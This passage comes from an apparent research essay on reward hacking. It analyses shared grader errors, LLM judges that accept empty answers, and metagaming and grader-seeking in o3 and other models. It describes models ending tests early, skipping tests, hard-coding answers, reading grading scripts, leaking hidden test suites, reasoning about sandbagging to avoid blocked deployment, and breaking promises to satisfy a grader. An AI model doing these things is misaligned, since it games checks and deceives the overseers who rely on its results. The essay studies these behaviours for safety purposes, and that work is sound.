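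where P is the average proxy reward that b earns there and T is its average true reward. If the error is positive, the grader overpays. To compare environments, we need behaviours that make sense in more than one of them, such as stopping a program before its tests run or answering in a confident tone. Errors are correlated across environments if graders that overpay one behaviour tend to be wrong about the same behaviours elsewhere.

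This correlation determines whether adding environments helps. Consider all the behaviours a model might try, and suppose the errors have standard deviation σ in each environment and correlation c between any two environments. The average error over K environments then has variance

σ² × (1 + (K − 1)c) / K.

With 100 environments and c = 0, the standard deviation of the average is 0.1σ, because rewards that are too high in some environments mostly cancel rewards that are too low in others. With c = 0.5, it is 0.71σ, and adding more environments barely lowers it.

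The correlation between proxy and true reward compares two rewards within an environment, so it doesn't measure whether environments share errors. Suppose there are two collections of 100 coding environments, and each environment has exactly one exploit that passes its tests. The same exploit works throughout the first collection, while each environment in the second has a different one. If the reference policy exploits equally often in both collections, each grader's correlation with the true reward can be the same in both. But a model that uses one exploit everywhere passes the tests in every environment of the first collection and in 1% of the second.

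### One exploit and K test harnesses

A test harness is the program that runs a task's tests and reports the result. Suppose a training collection uses K harnesses equally often, an exploit works on exactly one of them, and honest work passes the tests 30% of the time on each. A policy that always tries the exploit earns an average reward of 1/K, compared with 0.3 for honest work.

| Number of harnesses | Always exploit | Always work honestly | Higher proxy return |
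|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | Exploit |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Exploit |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.30 | Exploit |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.30 | Honest work |

The exploit earns more reward than honest work whenever it works in a larger share of environments than honest work solves. If the model solves only 5% of the tasks, this happens with up to 19 harnesses running equal-sized sets of environments, so harder tasks need more varied graders. The number of harnesses can mislead when some run more environments than others. If one of ten harnesses runs 40% of the environments, its exploit earns an average reward of 0.40, compared with 0.30 for honest work that solves 30%. Harnesses that look different can also have a part in common. GPT-OSS's fake command shell, for instance, worked on every problem in a collection built to be varied.

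The table leaves out policies that can tell which harness they face.

### How one discovery spreads

A shared harness also makes an exploit easier to find. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts in each of 400 environments at every training step, and finds a particular exploit by chance once in 100,000 attempts. If all 400 environments have the flaw, the first success takes about 16 steps on average. If only one has it, the first success takes about 6,250 steps. If each environment has its own flaw, equally hard to find, some exploit will still turn up after about 16 steps, but it will earn reward in only one environment.

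Because the environments share parameters, the first success also makes the model more likely to try the exploit on other tasks with similar files and instructions. If the environments share a harness, those attempts succeed too, and each success makes the model more likely to try the exploit again. If the harnesses are separate, most of those attempts fail, and a failure makes the model less likely to try again if another attempt at the same task succeeded. On very hard tasks, every attempt may fail, so trying the exploit where it doesn't work often isn't penalized.

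OpenAI saw this kind of spread while training a reasoning model to write code. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model found two exploits that worked in nearly every training environment. One ended the program before all the tests had run, and the other made the test framework skip tests. Training quickly reinforced both. Each exploit became much rarer after the team fixed the bugs that allowed it.

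The same model also found exploits specific to particular problems. It left functions unwritten where few tests covered them, and recovered solutions from compiled files that the engineers had forgotten to delete. These exploits caused smaller spikes and were harder to notice. A widespread exploit appears in almost any small sample of attempts, and the researchers spotted one of the two widespread exploits at about the same time as their automated monitor did. One advantage of shared graders is that a single repair can protect thousands of environments. The evidence comes from one training run, with no comparable run on more varied harnesses, so it doesn't show how much variety would have slowed the spread.

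### One AI judge in many subjects

An AI judge can make the same mistake in subjects that have little in common. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, noticed the mistake when a training run collapsed. The model had stopped solving problems and was writing a few words that announced a solution. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked these responses correct even though it was given the reference answer each time.

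They then tried ten nearly empty answers, such as a single punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, on twelve judges and five question sets. The table shows how often five of the judges accepted one of the opening phrases as correct.

| Judge | General questions | Open-ended reasoning | Primary-school maths | Secondary-school maths | Olympiad maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 73.0% | 76.1% | 86.5% | 88.7% | 91.1% |
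| Qwen2.5-72B | 67.0% | 68.3% | 90.9% | 87.8% | 82.3% |
| GPT-4o | 28.9% | 21.2% | 21.1% | 22.3% | 1.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.5% | 2.3% | 2.6% | 23.8% | 34.4% |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.0% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first two judges make the error on most questions in every subject. Claude 4 Sonnet makes it mostly on harder mathematics, so a designer who tested that judge on general questions would have missed it. Zhao and colleagues trained a judge, Master-RM-7B, to resist such answers, using 20,000 examples of opening sentences labelled as wrong. It also rejected phrases that were not among those examples, which suggests that this family of errors is fairly easy to repair once someone knows about it.

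Acceptance alone doesn't determine which flaw a model will learn to use, because the model must also produce the exploit. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine the two in a quantity they call exposure:

exposure = N × p × a.

Exposure is N × p × a, the expected number of rewarded exploits per training step. N is the number of attempts per step, and p is the share of the starting model's attempts that contain the pattern. The last factor, a, is the share of problems on which the judge accepts the pattern, so it measures how widely the problems share the judge's error. A pattern that appears in 2% of 256 attempts and passes on 60% of problems has an exposure of about 3.1.

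Lyu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems against seven judges. In all 12 main runs in which the model learned an exploit, the first exploit it learned had the highest exposure, but in only six of them did that exploit also have the highest acceptance rate. They also compared two judges using the same starting models. One judge accepted two of the empty answers on 63% and 61% of problems, and the other accepted them on 13% and 37%. The model learned to exploit the first judge in all three runs and the second in only one, even though the first was better at marking ordinary answers.

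This is the most direct evidence that a model is more likely to learn to exploit an error that is more widely shared. However, the experimenters had to add the patterns to the model's fine-tuning data, because only 19 of the original model's 174,760 sampled answers contained any of them. Exploitation also occurred on hard problems, which the model had originally solved about 17% of the time, but never on easy ones, which it had solved about 76% of the time. Honest work earns more reward on easy problems, so exploiting the error offers less advantage there, as in the harness example. Lyu and colleagues emphasise another cause, which is that their training method divides by the spread of rewards within a group, so a rare success on a hard problem changes the model more.

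Newer judges may be harder to fool this way. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted essentially one of the 14 empty answers that Lyu and colleagues tried. But a shared error doesn't have to be a fixed phrase. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small models on school mathematics using judges that had no reference answers. With one 3-billion-parameter judge, the share of a model's answers to new problems that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were correct fell from 33% to 25%. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were fluent solutions with a mistake, including one that was right at every step until the final addition. A filter for suspicious phrases wouldn't catch plausible mistakes like these, which are possible in any subject, although Wang tested only mathematics.

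### Judges that make the same mistakes

One remedy is to use judges from different companies, which works best if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on a multiple-choice test with four options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed more often when both were wrong, but so did accurate models from different companies.

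Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure that corrects for accuracy. It is

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement),

where chance agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would show. If two models each get 90% of two-option questions right, they agree 82% of the time by chance: 81% when both are right and 1% when both are wrong. If they actually agree 91% of the time, their similarity is 0.09 / 0.18 = 0.5. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option. Across 130 models, it rose with capability.

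Goel and colleagues also found that judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). The pattern held for all nine judges after correcting for the accuracy of the judged model. In training, a judge from the same family as the trained model could therefore over-reward the mistakes that model already tends to make.

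Neither paper looks at exploits that a model has learned through training. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) provides some evidence on these. Its models learned to get higher scores from a 3-billion-parameter judge by writing long, repetitive and overly agreeable replies. These exploits all worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, which was not used in the training. A stronger judge can therefore expose exploits that a weaker one rewards, but the exploits may still have partly worked on Claude, so the two judges may share some of the error.

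### Many graders on one answer

When several judges mark the same answer, the panel can correct a mistake by one of its members. But if the same panel grades every environment, all the environments share any errors the panel still makes. The alternative is to give each environment a single judge and use different judges for different environments. This does not correct errors within an environment, but it limits how far an exploit can spread.

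Suppose there are three judges. They can decide by majority vote in every environment, or each can grade a third of the environments. The table shows what an exploit earns if the model uses it in every environment.

| Judges that the exploit fools | Panel of three everywhere | One judge per environment |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 | 0.33 |
| Two | 1 | 0.67 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

If honest work earns 0.30, the first exploit earns less than honest work under the panel, but not under separate judges. If honest work earns 0.70, the first two exploits earn less than honest work under separate judges, but the panel gives the second one full reward. Neither arrangement helps against an exploit that fools all three judges, so the value of both depends on how often judges share errors.

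Two measurements from 2026 suggest that they often do. Both use the same arithmetic as the average error across environments, with judges in place of environments. If n judges have an average error correlation of c, together they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to choose the better of two responses. The models were right about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.4 independent judges. If two judges each err on 8% of items with that correlation, they err together on about 4.8% of items, compared with 0.64% if they were independent.

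Adding different judges to a panel is useful only if they are accurate enough. Ten judgements from five smaller open models, each prompted in two ways, had a correlation of only 0.21 and were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges, but the smaller models were much less accurate. When Hossain and colleagues combined six frontier models with the five open ones, the effective number of judges on the same items rose to 3.8, but the majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier models alone. On a second set, about the safety of responses, the mixed panel did better than the frontier panel (71.3% versus 68.0%).

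Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another. Together, the models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%, while a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. Better ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, even with access to the correct answers. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and no weighting can recover the right answer when every judge gives the same wrong one.

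These figures probably overstate how well a panel would work in training. They count mistakes on a fixed set of items, but training keeps rewarding whatever the panel accepts. This steers the model towards the errors the panel's members share. Asking one judge several times is even weaker than using a panel. Zhao and colleagues had judges reason before answering and took the majority of five verdicts. On primary-school maths, this raised Qwen2.5-72B's average acceptance of empty answers from 87.6% to 95.5%, though it lowered the rate in some other subjects.

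Designers tried panels of reward models, called ensembles, before AI judges became common. An ensemble scores each answer with several separately trained models and combines the scores. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) recount in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that earlier work found ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it, because their members share systematic errors.

### Combining different rewards

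Li and colleagues study graders that measure different things, such as correctness and brevity. Combining them can create an exploit even if both are accurate. Suppose a model can answer maths problems with bare guesses, which are always short and correct 10% of the time, or with worked solutions, which are correct 91% of the time and short 10% of the time. If correctness and brevity each earn 1, a guess earns 1.10 on average and a worked solution earns 1.01, so the combined reward is a flawed proxy for anyone who cares mainly about correct answers.

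The theorem covers any rule that treats two such rewards alike and gives credit for satisfying only one. If one approach is certain to earn the easier reward and the other is never certain to earn the harder one, idealised training ends with the easier approach, whatever the model did at first. When designers add the same brevity reward to every environment, they give them all the same error, because a short guess earns that reward in each one.

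Experiments with Qwen3-4B on mathematics show the same collapse. The table gives the share of new problems the model solved in at least one of four attempts, and the average answer length in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Training reward | Problems solved | Answer length |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Average of correctness and brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
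| Reward only if both hold | 21.9% | 9 |
| Brevity counts only if correct | 58.1% | 175 |

Lowering the weight on brevity didn't help here. If every attempt in a group is wrong, their rewards differ only because of brevity, and dividing by the spread of rewards cancels the weight. Rewarding only attempts that were both correct and short also failed, because a short guess is sometimes right and a long correct solution earned nothing.

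The last row shows the remedy that Li and colleagues propose. With their settings, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct long answer 0.5 and a correct short answer 1. To decide which reward should be the gate, they train the model briefly on each reward alone and choose the one that changes its outputs least, on the theory that exploits produce unusual text. This method picked correctness in every experiment.

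The correctness graders in those experiments checked known answers or ran real tests. If the test harness were flawed, an exploit would pass the correctness gate and could also receive the brevity reward. The short trial runs might not reveal the flaw if the model needs more time to find it.

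## Policies that read the task and reason about the grader

Using varied graders limits a model that relies on one exploit everywhere, but it does much less against a model that reads each task, works out what the grader will score, and produces that. Suppose the training tasks use ten harnesses, each with its own exploit, and honest work passes the tests 30% of the time. The table shows the average proxy reward of four policies on those harnesses and on a new one.

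| Policy | Ten training harnesses | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Always use the same exploit | 0.10 | 0 |
| Recognise the harness and use the exploit stored for it | 1.00 | 0 |
| Work out what the grader scores and produce it | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Work honestly | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The stored exploits fail on the new harness because none of them fits it. The policy that works out what the grader scores doesn't rely on stored exploits. The table gives it an assumed 60% chance of finding a working exploit on any harness, old or new, so adding harnesses doesn't lower its reward. The stored exploits still earn the most in training, so the table can't show which policy training would produce.

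Nothing in the rule itself is dishonest, since the same policy will repair the leap-year rule when the tests are thorough.

### A belief about the grader, then a choice

Let x be everything the model can read before it acts, including the instructions and files. The model can't see the grader g, but x is evidence about it. By Bayes' rule, the model's belief in each possible grader is

b(g | x) ∝ b(g) × Pr(x | g),

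where b(g) is how common such graders are in the model's experience, and Pr(x | g) is how often tasks with that grader look like this one. The policy then picks the action a with the highest expected proxy reward,

Σ b(g | x) × P_g(a),

where P_g(a) is what grader g pays for a on average. This is the same reasoning as in a mixture with hidden context, except that the evidence comes from reading instead of from rejected attempts.

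In the date task, suppose the grader is either narrow, checking only the date in the bug report, or broad, checking many leap days. An attempt to repair the rule passes either grader 70% of the time. Hard-coding the date passes the narrow grader 95% of the time and never passes the broad one. If the model assigns probability q to the grader being narrow, hard-coding has an expected reward of 0.95q, which exceeds the repair's 0.7 when q is above about 0.74.

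Suppose half of all such tasks have narrow graders. A model that ignores the wording of the task will repair the rule, for a reward of 0.70. Suppose also that the bug report mentions a single date in 80% of tasks with a narrow grader and 20% of those with a broad one. A model that uses this clue assigns a probability of 0.80 to a narrow grader when the report mentions a single date, and hard-codes the date for an expected reward of 0.76. After any other report, the probability is 0.20 and the model repairs the rule. Its average proxy reward rises from 0.70 to 0.73, but its average true reward falls from 0.70 to 0.35 because it hard-codes the date in half of all tasks.

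A network doesn't have to do this arithmetic to behave this way. Its choices only have to shift when the evidence about the grader shifts, and experimenters can test that.

### When it pays to look for the grader

A model with a command line can also go looking for the grader. If it finds the grading script, it can choose its action after learning what the script checks. The expected gain from finding out, before any costs, is

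Σ b(g | x) × maxₐ P_g(a) − maxₐ Σ b(g | x) × P_g(a).

In the first sum, the model picks the best action for each grader, while in the second it picks one action for all of them. Looking is worthwhile if the difference between the sums outweighs the time, tokens or risk of a penalty involved. The table applies this to the date task.

| Belief that the grader is narrow | Repair | Hard-code | Look first, at no cost | Highest cost worth paying |
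|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.475 | 0.825 | 0.125 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.855 | 0.925 | 0.07 |

Reading the grading script is most valuable at a belief of 0.74, where the two actions are equally good and reading is worth about 0.18. It is worth little when the belief is close to 0 or 1. A model that never opens a grading script may therefore be ignoring the grader, or its belief may be so close to certain that reading the script would add little.

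Looking at the grader can lower or raise the average true reward, depending on the model's initial belief. At a belief of 0.5, looking lowers it from 0.70 to 0.35, because the model would otherwise have repaired the rule every time. At 0.8, looking raises it from 0 to 0.14, because the model would otherwise have hard-coded the date every time and now repairs the rule whenever it finds a broad grader.

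Hiding the script makes a search less likely to succeed, which lowers the expected gain from searching. If a search succeeds one time in ten, and a failed search leaves the model's belief unchanged, the expected gain at a belief of 0.5 falls from 0.125 to 0.0125. Even a small penalty on long sessions could then discourage the search.

Current models look for graders. In their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark and colleagues examined checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, the checkpoints opened grading scripts or ran searches aimed at the grader in up to a third of attempts. One checkpoint found a file called grader.py that checked for a certain way of parsing text, and it added that pattern to code that didn't need it.

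A model can also use its submissions to get information. The paper describes how GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests by the evaluation organisation METR, put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal the contents of a hidden test suite. According to SC Magazine UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, METR (2026) also found that an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face seemed to come mainly from an effort to understand a scorer. But careful programmers also read tests to learn what their code should do, so reading them is not suspicious in itself.

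### Four habits that can occur separately

Reasoning about the grader, suspecting a test, acting on the grader's preferences and exploiting its mistakes often occur together, though each can occur alone. Most measurements capture only one or two of them.

| What occurs | What is absent | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Metagaming | Evaluation awareness | A model obeys an instruction in case an unmentioned monitor is watching, without considering whether it is in a test |
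| Evaluation awareness | Reward-seeking | A model remarks that the company in its prompt looks invented, then files the same accurate report it would have filed anyway |
| Reward-seeking | Reward hacking | A model writes correct code with single quotes because it believes the grader prefers them, and users don't care either way |
| Reward hacking | Metagaming | The racing boat that circles for power-ups has no concept of a scoring process |

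*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) measures some of these distinctions. In its test, a user claims to be one of the assistant's graders and makes a request. A second model reads the assistant's private reasoning and separately records whether it mentions the grader, whether it treats the grader as a reason to comply, and whether it suspects a trick. An assistant that mentions the grader only to dismiss the claim is marked as mentioning the grader, and perhaps as suspecting a trick, but not as treating the grader as a reason to comply. The second model doesn't see the assistant's answer, so these labels describe only the assistant's reasoning, not what it did.

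### Metagaming in the training of o3

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks this kind of reasoning through a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed at capabilities and came before any safety training. The researchers ran checkpoints through Apollo Research's alignment tests, which put a model in a situation where misconduct looks useful and record what it does.

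Over this period, the share of attempts in which the model wrote that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training contained no alignment environments. The share stayed at zero on capability tests. Metagaming, the broader category, increased on both kinds of test. In an impossible programming task, for example, the model wrote about whether hidden tests would detect how it had got around the requirements.

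Longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase. In a task called Log Falsification, where the model records readings above a permitted limit and is under pressure to alter them, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same. The model also didn't get significantly better at telling test transcripts from real ones when asked afterwards, so it seems to have mainly become more inclined to bring up whether it was being tested.

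Reasoning about the evaluation also depended on what the model stood to gain. In one version of a quiz, the model learned that scoring above a certain threshold would block its deployment, and this reasoning increased over training. In another version, scoring below the threshold would block deployment, so the model had no reason to underperform, and there was no comparable increase. If the model had merely picked up a phrase about tests, it should have used it in both versions.

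A keyword list would have missed much of this. As training went on, the model increasingly used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for graders and overseers outside the task. It also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, more often than "OpenAI", and applied it loosely to anything to do with deception or evaluation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual reading to find these terms.

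Successful reward hacking remained very rare in the training environments, as far as the researchers could observe, so successful cheating alone probably doesn't explain why reasoning about the grader increased. This reasoning probably also helps with honest work, because guessing what a hidden test will check is a good way to resolve a vague instruction. If so, repairing flawed graders would remove the rewarded exploits but leave the habit of reasoning about the grader, which could produce an exploit later when the model encounters a grader that accepts one.

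The model did not become generally misaligned. It showed no misaligned behaviour on Betley and colleagues' questions or on a test about its goals. In a task that asked it to show a safety board its answers to a private survey, it misbehaved about as often at the end of the period as at the beginning, although by the end it reasoned much more about oversight.

OpenAI's later training, including safety training, had mixed effects. The table compares the last checkpoint from this period with the released o3.

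| Test | Metagaming before | Metagaming in the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible programming task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Quiz where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log Falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

In the quiz, misaligned actions rose from 1.7% to 10.8% as metagaming increased. In Log Falsification, they fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had started behaving well there for good reasons or was still reasoning about the grader without writing it down. Training against the written reasoning could make matters worse by teaching the model to avoid detection.

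Metagaming seems rare in ordinary use. After manual review, the researchers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled conversations from OpenAI's internal use of its coding tool Codex, and in about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The two rates aren't comparable because they come from different models and use different units, and neither would include reasoning that a model doesn't write down.

### Changing what the model believes the grader rewards

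A chain of thought can mention a grader that had no influence on the answer, or omit one that did. Højmark and colleagues therefore change the model's belief b about the grader, keep the task x fixed, and measure how the model's behaviour changes.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt does not work well, because a capable model may recognise the statement as a test. In one transcript, a model faced with a conflict between graders and users gave an answer that looked loyal to users, but its reason was that graders would reward it.

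The researchers instead use synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and manuals that treat some claim as true. They make two copies of the same model. One learns that the grader prefers a feature f, such as list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python), and that another authority prefers the alternative, ordinary loops. The other copy learns the reverse. Then

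grader gap = rate of f (grader wants f, other wants not-f) − rate of f (grader wants not-f, other wants f).

If 90% of one copy's programs use comprehensions and 40% of the other's do, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that follows the other authority has a negative gap, and one that ignores both has a gap of zero.

An opposing authority is necessary because a model can infer one party's wishes from another's. In early trials without one, the researchers tested a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership. After learning that a fictional European regulation favored comprehensions, the model concluded that the leadership must support the regulation, so it wrote comprehensions to please them. A model could likewise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards. Documents that give the two parties opposite preferences prevent this inference.

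The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and the European regulation. The regulation served as a control that few models would have reason to care about. The researchers varied the type of quotation mark and whether code should catch errors or fail immediately, as well as the use of comprehensions. They used about 4,600 documents for each belief. The documents described what an authority wanted but never showed a model complying, so there was no behaviour to imitate.

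#### The gap over training

Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints, one for every combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions, and ran the copies on 14 coding tests. On average, the gap grew over training in every pair that included the grader, and changed comparatively little in pairs such as users against leadership. If later checkpoints had only become more responsive to fine-tuning, the gap should have grown in the other pairs too.

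The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about keeping a promise, but the evidence was mixed on longer programming exercises and on coding tasks with an ethical dilemma. Models also seemed to recall the invented facts less often in complicated settings, so a small gap there could reflect weaker belief in those facts rather than less interest in the grader. The researchers consider several other explanations for the overall rise, including longer reasoning, and find none adequate. However, all four checkpoints come from a single training run.

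#### Honesty when the grader doesn't want it

Choosing quotation marks is harmless, so the researchers also tested honesty. In the promise task, the model needs administrator rights to finish a program. To get them, it has to promise a supervisor never to use an editing tool that it needs to finish the program. One copy of the model learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other learned the reverse.

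| Checkpoint | Promise broken, grader wants completion | Promise broken, grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

For most comparisons, the paper measures the gap in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because a raw rate has little room to change when it is already near 0 or 100%. A rise from 1% to 5% increases the log-odds by 1.65, while a rise from 48% to 52% increases them by only 0.16. The gaps in the table are about 0.75 and 4.2 in log-odds, so the late checkpoint is far more sensitive by this measure as well as by raw rate.

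The late checkpoint broke promises about as often after fine-tuning on documents about a grader that rewards completion as it did before, which suggests that it already expected graders to reward completion. Fine-tuning on documents that described the opposite kind of grader caused a large change, and it then mostly kept its promise. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after *either* set of documents, perhaps because both discuss honesty at length. In a second test, on falsified reports, the gap between the two sets was again small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

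One transcript from the late checkpoint shows the conflict explicitly. The model wrote that the leadership counts any broken promise as a failure, and it considered admitting that it couldn't finish. It then concluded that this admission would fail the grader's tests, so it made the promise and broke it. The researchers chose this example for its clarity, so the rates in the table are better evidence.

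#### Checks on models with known habits

Højmark and colleagues tested the measure on models whose preferences they knew, because a measure that always pointed to the grader would have given the same results. They trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measure identified the right authority each time. On three other tests, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version, since the original model already favoured the grader. The measure may also have some bias towards the grader, in which case changes in the gap are more reliable than its absolute size.

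They then tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on coding tasks until the models tampered with the tests. The table gives the average gap in the grader's favour between comprehensions and loops on short Python tasks.

| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

For GPT-OSS, this is some of the best evidence that learning to cheat can produce more than a set of tricks. The documents never mention tampering with tests, and a trick for editing test files can't help a model choose between a comprehension and a loop. The result for Kimi is much weaker. Its increase of 13 points is probably real, because five repeated runs of one setting on a smaller model ended with rates within four points of each other. But those runs shared most of their documents, and fully independent runs would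 presumably vary more. Redwood's researchers had also judged, before any comparison with the measurements, that GPT-OSS learned to seek reward faster than Kimi and reasoned about it more openly.

Following the grader on a choice between loops is very different from exploiting a flawed grader in an unfamiliar field. The tests mostly involve short programs, and a gap is only a difference between authorities that the experimenters named. OpenAI's published rules for its models might have a stronger influence than the grader, but the experiment didn't include them.

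### Grader awareness in system cards

Developers now report related findings in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes early checkpoints that speculated about a grader when the task had not mentioned one. In one case, the model had to put a promotional message into a business's scheduling tool. Unsure whether to add the company's signature, it listed what "the grader probably checks". In another, a user asked it to schedule a lesson for a date that had already passed. The model guessed that the clock in the grader's environment might show an earlier date, and did not ask the user about it.

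In another example, a version of the model without the usual safeguards faced two requirements that it couldn't fully satisfy together. It favoured the one that the grader could easily check, on the grounds that failing it would certainly lose marks, while the grader probably couldn't verify the other. The model's stated reasoning amounts to maximising expected proxy reward under a belief about the grader.

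Anthropic also looked for such reasoning inside the network. Its researchers sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and recorded the network's internal activity at 50 random points in each. A tool translated that activity into short descriptions, and a Claude model judged whether the descriptions concerned a grader. In about 5% of episodes, grader awareness appeared although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In 0.5% of all episodes, the model also seemed to be adapting its behaviour to game the grader. Anthropic doesn't consider these rates precise. The 5% may be too low because of the sparse sampling, and the translations can contain errors.

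The final version of Opus 4.8 showed no clear cases of the overt reasoning seen in the early checkpoints, and it misled users about its success less often than earlier models did. So more grader awareness in training doesn't necessarily mean worse conduct after release. But the improvement is reassuring only to the extent that the model sees the conduct tests as different from the graders it has learned to satisfy.

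The evidence for Claude Fable 5 comes closer to showing cause and effect. According to Højmark and colleagues' summary of Anthropic's card for the model, its internal activity differed between environments that were easy to exploit and those that were not, and the difference became clearer over training. When researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward. The representation was therefore useful, but it could have helped the model understand its tasks as well as exploit them. Suppression can also make a model's work worse in general, as in the Opus 4.8 card, where suppressing similar representations of being evaluated somewhat lowered the quality of the model's output.

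### Ordinary problem-solving or a desire for reward

A sceptic can explain much of the written reasoning without supposing that the model wants anything from its grader. A language model receives only text, and a good reader asks who wrote a text and why. Many of these prompts contain invented companies, impossible instructions or obvious temptations, which are evidence that someone has constructed a test. Students also ask what an examiner is looking for, which doesn't mean they don't care about the subject. The definition of metagaming also depends on what lies "outside" the story of a task, a boundary that exists mainly in the designer's mind.

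This explanation fits many of the transcripts. A model that reasons about what hidden tests will check may just be trying to write complete code, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya agree that metagaming is not harmful in itself. They also found that they often couldn't tell from the reasoning why the model had misbehaved. The explanation fits less well for the lesson with the impossible date, where asking the user was the obvious way to resolve the confusion. It fits least well for the broken promise, because the leadership's wishes were clear from the documents and the model acted against them.

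Another sceptical explanation is that training leaves behind reflexes. A model might pad its reports or claim success because this once earned reward, and keep doing so after a user has made clear that it doesn't help. Such behaviour doesn't track anyone's preferences. The contrastive experiment tests this idea well because the two copies start with identical reflexes. A reflex for writing loops would survive in both copies and wouldn't contribute to the difference between them, but the copies diverged according to what they had just learned about the grader. Reflexes may still explain many exploits in everyday use, since a model can act on reflex in some settings and pursue the grader's approval in others.

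The measure cannot distinguish a model that seeks approval for its own sake from one that seeks it to protect another aim, such as avoiding retraining. Both will follow the grader while its scores have consequences, so both can have a gap of 78 points. The difference matters for safety because, once the scores no longer affect the model, one that seeks approval for its own sake has reason to keep pleasing the grader, while one with another aim has reason to stop.

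In principle, the same method could test for this by adding documents stating that the scores have no effect on training or deployment. A model that used approval only as a means should then have a smaller gap. But a gap that stayed the same would be hard to interpret. The model might want approval for its own sake, it might not believe the documents, or it might have followed graders for so long that it no longer needs a reason.

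## Same reward, different spread

Højmark and colleagues kept the task fixed and changed what the model believed about its grader. Other researchers have kept the reward fixed and changed another part of training, such as the prompt or the documents the model read beforehand. The proxy and the true reward are the same in every run, so the pair is equally hackable, but the amount of hacking or wider misconduct after training can differ greatly.

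### Asking for the exploit

The simplest such change is inoculation prompting, in which the training prompt permits or requests the behaviour that the designers want to avoid. Two teams tested the idea at the same time and published in the same month. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, worked mostly with small open models, while Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, worked mostly with GPT-4.1. Both used supervised fine-tuning, which takes four steps:

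1. Collect prompts and example answers that show a useful skill together with an exploit. In the date task, these could be well-formed functions that hard-code 29 February 2024.
2. Add an instruction to each prompt that asks for the exploit, such as an instruction to write code that works only on the test shown.
3. Fine-tune the model on the new prompts and the old answers.
4. Remove the instruction and test the model on ordinary prompts.

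A model that follows instructions would already hard-code the date when asked to, so training it to do so changes little. Without the instruction, training has to make the model more inclined to hard-code in general.

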